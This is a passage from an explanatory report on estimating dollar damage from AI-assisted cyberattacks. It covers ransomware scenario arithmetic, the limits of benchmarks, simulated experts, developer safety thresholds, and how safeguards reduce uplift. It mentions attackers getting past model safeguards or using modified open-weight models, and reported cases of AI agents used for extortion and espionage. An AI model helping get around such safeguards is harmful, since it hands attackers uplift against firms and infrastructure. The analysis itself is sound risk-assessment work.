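| Gang of about ten (OC3) | Flooding a service with traffic | Banks, retailers, telecoms firms |
| Gang of about ten (OC3) | Ransomware | Small enterprise |
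| Gang of about ten (OC3) | Ransomware | Large enterprise |
| State-level team (OC4) | Sabotage of the power supply | Regional electricity company |
| State-level team (OC4) | Sabotage of the power supply | Electricity company serving several states |
| Top national unit (OC5) | Espionage with malware that rewrites itself | Weapons manufacturer |

Each scenario has two estimates, one for the state of the art in AI in October 2025 and one for a hypothetical model that can reliably solve every task in two benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench. Cybench has 40 security exercises in which the solver must find a hidden piece of text, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws for which companies had paid rewards.

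With the AI of October 2025, expected damage rises in seven of the nine scenarios. The largest proportional rise is for amateur phishing, which is essentially the invoice fraud the manufacturer worried about. Damage is greater still at the higher level. AI brings in more attackers in some scenarios and raises the chance of success in others, but the number of attempts per attacker is never the main cause of the increase.

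Murray and colleagues kept only scenarios where they expected AI to help noticeably, so an increase in seven of the nine is weak evidence about cybercrime in general. They count harm only in dollars, even though a power cut can affect hospitals. They also exclude entirely new attacks, such as an AI agent attacking automated vehicles with an AI worm. In the methodology paper, they argue that such scenarios are probably a small part of the risk over the 12 months that followed, which have now passed.

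### Ransomware against small firms

The scenario Murray and colleagues document most fully is a ransomware attack on a firm with 75 to 250 employees. A gang of about ten people breaks in through a known flaw in a public web application, copies the firm's data, encrypts its systems, and demands a ransom both for the key and for not publishing the data.

The baseline begins with about 700 criminal partners of ransomware services. Roughly 200 of these are gangs of the right size, 80 of those attack firms of this size, 32 of those both copy and encrypt data, and about 10 get in through software flaws. Each gang makes about 200 attempts a year. To succeed, it has to complete nine steps whose chances range from 50% to 90%, and the product is 6.4%. Recovery costs the victim about $650,000. About 30% of victims pay a ransom averaging $550,000, which adds $165,000 per successful attack. With the damage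 rounded to $0.8 million, the total is

10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million = $102 million a year

The paper also lists the most likely value of each input with AI. Multiplying these in the same way gives a rough comparison.

| | Without AI | AI of October 2025 | AI that solves both benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 10 | 12 | 18 |
| Attempts per gang per year | 200 | 215 | 250 |
| Chance of success | 6.4% | 11% | 14% |
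| Damage per success | $0.82 million | $0.91 million | $0.95 million |
| Product | about $100 million | about $260 million | about $590 million |
| Simulated range (5th to 95th percentile) | – | $9 million to $1.7 billion | $30 million to $2.9 billion |

In the simulation, the most likely total for October 2025 is $103 million. This figure isn't comparable with the $102 million baseline, because it is the peak of a very lopsided distribution and the baseline is a product of single values. The small difference between them therefore doesn't show that AI adds nothing to the damage.

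The width of the range is a bigger problem. The upper end is about 200 times the lower end, so the uncertainty at one level of AI is far larger than the difference between the levels. If a regulator set a limit of $300 million a year in damage from this kind of attack, it couldn't tell from the estimate for October 2025 whether the risk was above or below that limit.

Even the baseline is fragile, because its 700 partners come from only eight ransomware services, while Murray and colleagues think about 80 exist. If the other 72 services had ten partners each, the number of gangs and the damage would both double. As a check, they scale up the gangs' income and get about $600 million in ransoms worldwide, reasonably close to the $813 million that the analysis firm Chainalysis reported for 2024. This supports the ransom figures, but ransoms are only a fifth of the estimated damage.

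### From benchmark scores to real attacks

Benchmarks often test skills that are only loosely related to the crime being modelled. Neither benchmark tests persuasion, so the estimate of how many victims pay is based on Cybench, on the grounds that its cryptography exercises give some indication of the quality of the encryption. Several of the human experts found it hard to draw any conclusion about ransom negotiations from such tasks. Benchmarks also leave out much of what makes real attacks difficult, such as the risk that a failed attempt will set off an alarm in a company's network.

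The method also has to convert a model's score into a single "hardest task". On BountyBench, the best system available had found five flaws, ranked 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41 in difficulty out of 47. Murray and colleagues add these ranks to get 113. The first 14 ranks total 105, so they treat the system as able to solve tasks 1 to 14 and nothing harder. It had actually solved only two of those 14, along with three tasks that this conversion puts far beyond its ability. They admit that the procedure is imperfect, but every estimate that uses BountyBench depends on it.

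The scores are out of date as well. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about 20% of Cybench in early 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55% of a slightly smaller set that autumn. Developers have released several generations of models since then, so the last column is probably a better guide to current models than the October 2025 column. But once models solve the whole benchmark, it can't distinguish a model that barely manages the hardest task from one that solves it easily. The analysts would then need a harder benchmark and a new round of estimates. One scenario can take experts up to a month of part-time work, so they will struggle to keep their estimates current as new models are released.

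### When the estimators disagree

Murray and colleagues invited 43 cybersecurity experts to take part in a modified Delphi study, in which experts make estimates separately, discuss their reasons and then estimate again. Nine agreed. Because the process takes so long, these experts covered only the small-firm ransomware scenario. For all nine scenarios, the team also instructed a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to answer as five different security specialists. One human expert checked its answers for implausible values.

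On the ransomware scenario, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of gangs, were often lower, by as much as 70%. These gaps compound when estimates are multiplied. If the simulated experts put both the number of gangs and the attempts per gang 70% below the human estimates, their total number of attempts is 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of the human figure. The human experts also expected a much larger increase in total damage than the simulated experts did, sometimes more than ten times as large. The figures in the table above come from the simulated experts, so they may well be too low.

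The simulated experts agreed with each other more than the human experts did, but this doesn't show that they were accurate. They are one model given five job descriptions, so they probably miss the same things, like the office assistant's similar filters. The human estimates have faults too. One expert gave a value that was a third of the baseline for a parameter that AI was supposed to increase, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI.

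Some of the strangest results probably come from the way the simulated experts express uncertainty. In two scenarios, espionage and ransomware against large enterprises, the AI of October 2025 appears to reduce the damage. The simulated experts argued that AI tools would mislead skilled attackers or slow them down, but they also tended to give narrower ranges than the baseline, which lowers the average. For quantities, the method averages the lower limit, the most likely value and the upper limit, counting the most likely value four times. If the baseline for attempts is 200, with limits of 50 and 1,200, the average is 342. A simulated expert who thinks AI helps attackers a little might answer 220, with limits of 100 and 500. The average then drops to 247, so the estimated damage falls even though the most likely number of attempts has risen.

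### What attackers have done since

Reported attacks suggest that some of these estimates were too low. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, describe two cases that Anthropic disclosed in 2025. In one, a criminal with limited technical skills used an AI coding agent to extort 17 organisations in a single month. That pace would amount to 204 targets a year, about as many as the baseline assumes for a gang of ten. The simulated experts had expected AI to raise a gang's attempts by only 8%. The case may not be representative, because the criminal didn't encrypt anything, which made the work easier, and Anthropic had reason to publish a striking example. One case can't establish an average, but it suggests that the experts should have given more weight to the upper end of their range.

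In the other case, a Chinese state-sponsored group had AI do 80 to 90% of the tactical work in an espionage campaign. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI mainly hinders skilled spies, though the group might have done just as well without it.

AI can also help attackers find more software flaws, but this wouldn't necessarily increase the damage from ransomware. The baseline assumes that gangs already have more potential victims than they can handle and are limited by their working hours. Extra flaws would therefore add little damage unless AI also saved the gangs time.

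Defenders can use AI too, for example to find flaws before a gang does and fix them. Murray and colleagues leave out any response by defenders because they expect attackers to adopt AI faster. To the extent that defenders keep up, the estimates are too high.

In principle, crime statistics could test the estimates. In the methodology paper, Murray and colleagues say there is good reason to review a model if it predicts a tenfold increase in damage that never appears in the statistics. Smaller increases are much harder to check. On the figures above, the AI of October 2025 would raise ransom payments in the small-firm scenario from about $21 million to $60 million a year, an increase equal to about 5% of all ransoms paid worldwide in 2024. The average ransom payment in one large survey halved between 2024 and 2025, and a swing of that size would hide the increase.

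### Thresholds in developers' safety frameworks

Developers mostly don't estimate damage in this way. Their safety frameworks set capability thresholds. If tests show that a model can do a certain dangerous thing, the developer has to apply certain safeguards. Jackson and colleagues collected the thresholds for cyberattacks, including these:

| Developer | Threshold, in substance | Number included |
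|---|---|---|
| OpenAI ("High") | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of valuable flaws | None |
| Google DeepMind | Helps enough with high-impact attacks to cause additional severe harm | None |
| Magic | Makes it cheaper for an expert to find unknown flaws or break critical infrastructure | At least ten times cheaper |
| Meta | Finds and exploits flaws in popular, well-protected software | Flaws that take expert teams a month or more to find |

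These thresholds are practical because a developer can test whether a model automates an attack without knowing how many ransomware gangs exist, and can act before anyone suffers a loss. This is a serious argument for them, given how wide the dollar estimates are.

Jackson and colleagues object that many of the thresholds rely on words such as "meaningful" and "material", and often omit who is using the model or what the comparison is. The thresholds also treat risk as yes or no, so a model just below the line counts as safe. Developers have sometimes removed definite figures from their frameworks. OpenAI's 2023 draft suggested that a model might be high-risk if it more than doubled the productivity of people carrying out cyber operations, but the current version has no such figure. Stelling and colleagues report that xAI's draft contained specific capability thresholds, that Grok 4 exceeded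 the ones for cyberattacks, and that the final framework omitted them. Quinn and colleagues also allowed managers to revisit a risk limit, but there the organisation itself bore the loss.

Thresholds aimed at catastrophes can also miss ordinary crime. OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The last column of the ransomware table amounts to about 620 successful attacks a year at just under $1 million each. Neither a single attack nor the yearly total of $590 million comes near that definition, but hundreds of firms would still lose their data. Meta comes closer to covering this kind of harm, because one of its thresholds concerns widespread economic damage from fraud and scams.

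Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks of 12 developers on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. No developer stated its risk tolerance as a combination of probability and severity, and none showed that its safeguards would keep residual risk below its tolerance. Almost none sought outside advice or public input on how much risk to tolerate, although the public bears most of it.

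SaferAI, which carried out the evaluation, also promotes the quantitative method, and developers that model risk score higher on its criteria. It also helped G42 write its framework, which came third. The scores measure what developers have promised in writing, so a careful developer with a vague framework scores badly. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy that had earned it 34%. But the finding on risk tolerance doesn't depend on how the evaluators weighted their criteria, because anyone can check whether the frameworks state a probability.

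Jackson and colleagues would like thresholds to use probabilities, and they also recommend Bayesian networks. Suppose a regulator sets a limit of $100 million in additional damage a year. Analysts think there is a 30% chance that a new model really helps ransomware gangs, in which case it would add $500 million. The expected increase is $150 million, which is over the limit. A trial then finds that testers do no better with the model than without it. If the model were harmless, the trial would give this result 80% of the time, and if it were harmful, 30% of the time. The chance that the model helps gangs falls to

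(0.3 × 0.3) / (0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.8) = 14%

and the expected increase falls to about $69 million. A yes-or-no threshold has no way to take account of such a result unless it changes the answer. The weakness is that somebody has to supply the 30% and the $500 million, and the experts on ransomware couldn't agree on such figures to within a factor of ten.

### How safeguards enter the estimate

Murray and colleagues estimate damage by assuming that every attacker has full use of the model's dangerous capabilities, either by getting around its safeguards or by modifying an open-weight model. They justify this with evidence that determined attackers can still get past the safeguards of leading models. Because their figures don't account for any protection from safeguards, they are closer to inherent risk than to residual risk.

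One suggestion for later versions is to multiply the damage estimate by the probability that an attacker gets access to the model. That factor should apply only to the increase in damage from AI, because a gang that can't get the model's help will carry on as before. In the small-firm scenario, AI adds about $160 million to a baseline of $100 million. If safeguards stop four out of five gangs from getting help, the increase falls to $32 million and the total to $132 million. Multiplying the whole $260 million by one fifth would give $52 million, which is less than the baseline damage without AI.

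Gangs also share what they learn. If 20% is instead the chance that a method of defeating the safeguards becomes public, the expected increase is still $32 million, but the actual increase is either zero or the full $160 million. The developer should then prepare to find and fix such a weakness quickly, because the harm to victims until it is fixed would be well above the average.

The value of one developer's safeguards also depends on what else criminals can use. If a free model without effective safeguards would already add $120 million in damage, perfect safeguards on the new model prevent only the remaining $40 million. A developer deciding whether to release its model needs to know the $40 million. A regulator also needs to know the full $160 million, because otherwise every developer could count only the damage its model adds to what others already allow, and nobody would be responsible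 for the total. According to Stelling and colleagues, the OpenAI and Anthropic frameworks both allow this kind of comparison. The Anthropic policy they assessed let the company lower its safeguards if a competitor had already released a similarly dangerous model without them.

Safeguards may also reduce help without removing it. If a gang's requests go to an older model, as can happen with Claude Fable 5.1, the gang may still get some help, so the analyst should move it to a lower level of AI in the table rather than back to the baseline.

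The frameworks require safeguards but rarely specify how well these must work. Stelling and colleagues found no developer with a measurable standard, such as a jailbreak success rate below 1%. A developer could measure how well its safeguards work by giving testers the same hacking tasks with no model, with the unprotected model and with the protected one. If the success rate were 10% without a model, 30% with the unprotected model and 14% with the protected one, the safeguards would have removed four fifths of the uplift. The testers would have to be allowed to try to defeat the safeguards, as gangs would, and the developer would have to repeat the test whenever it changed the model.
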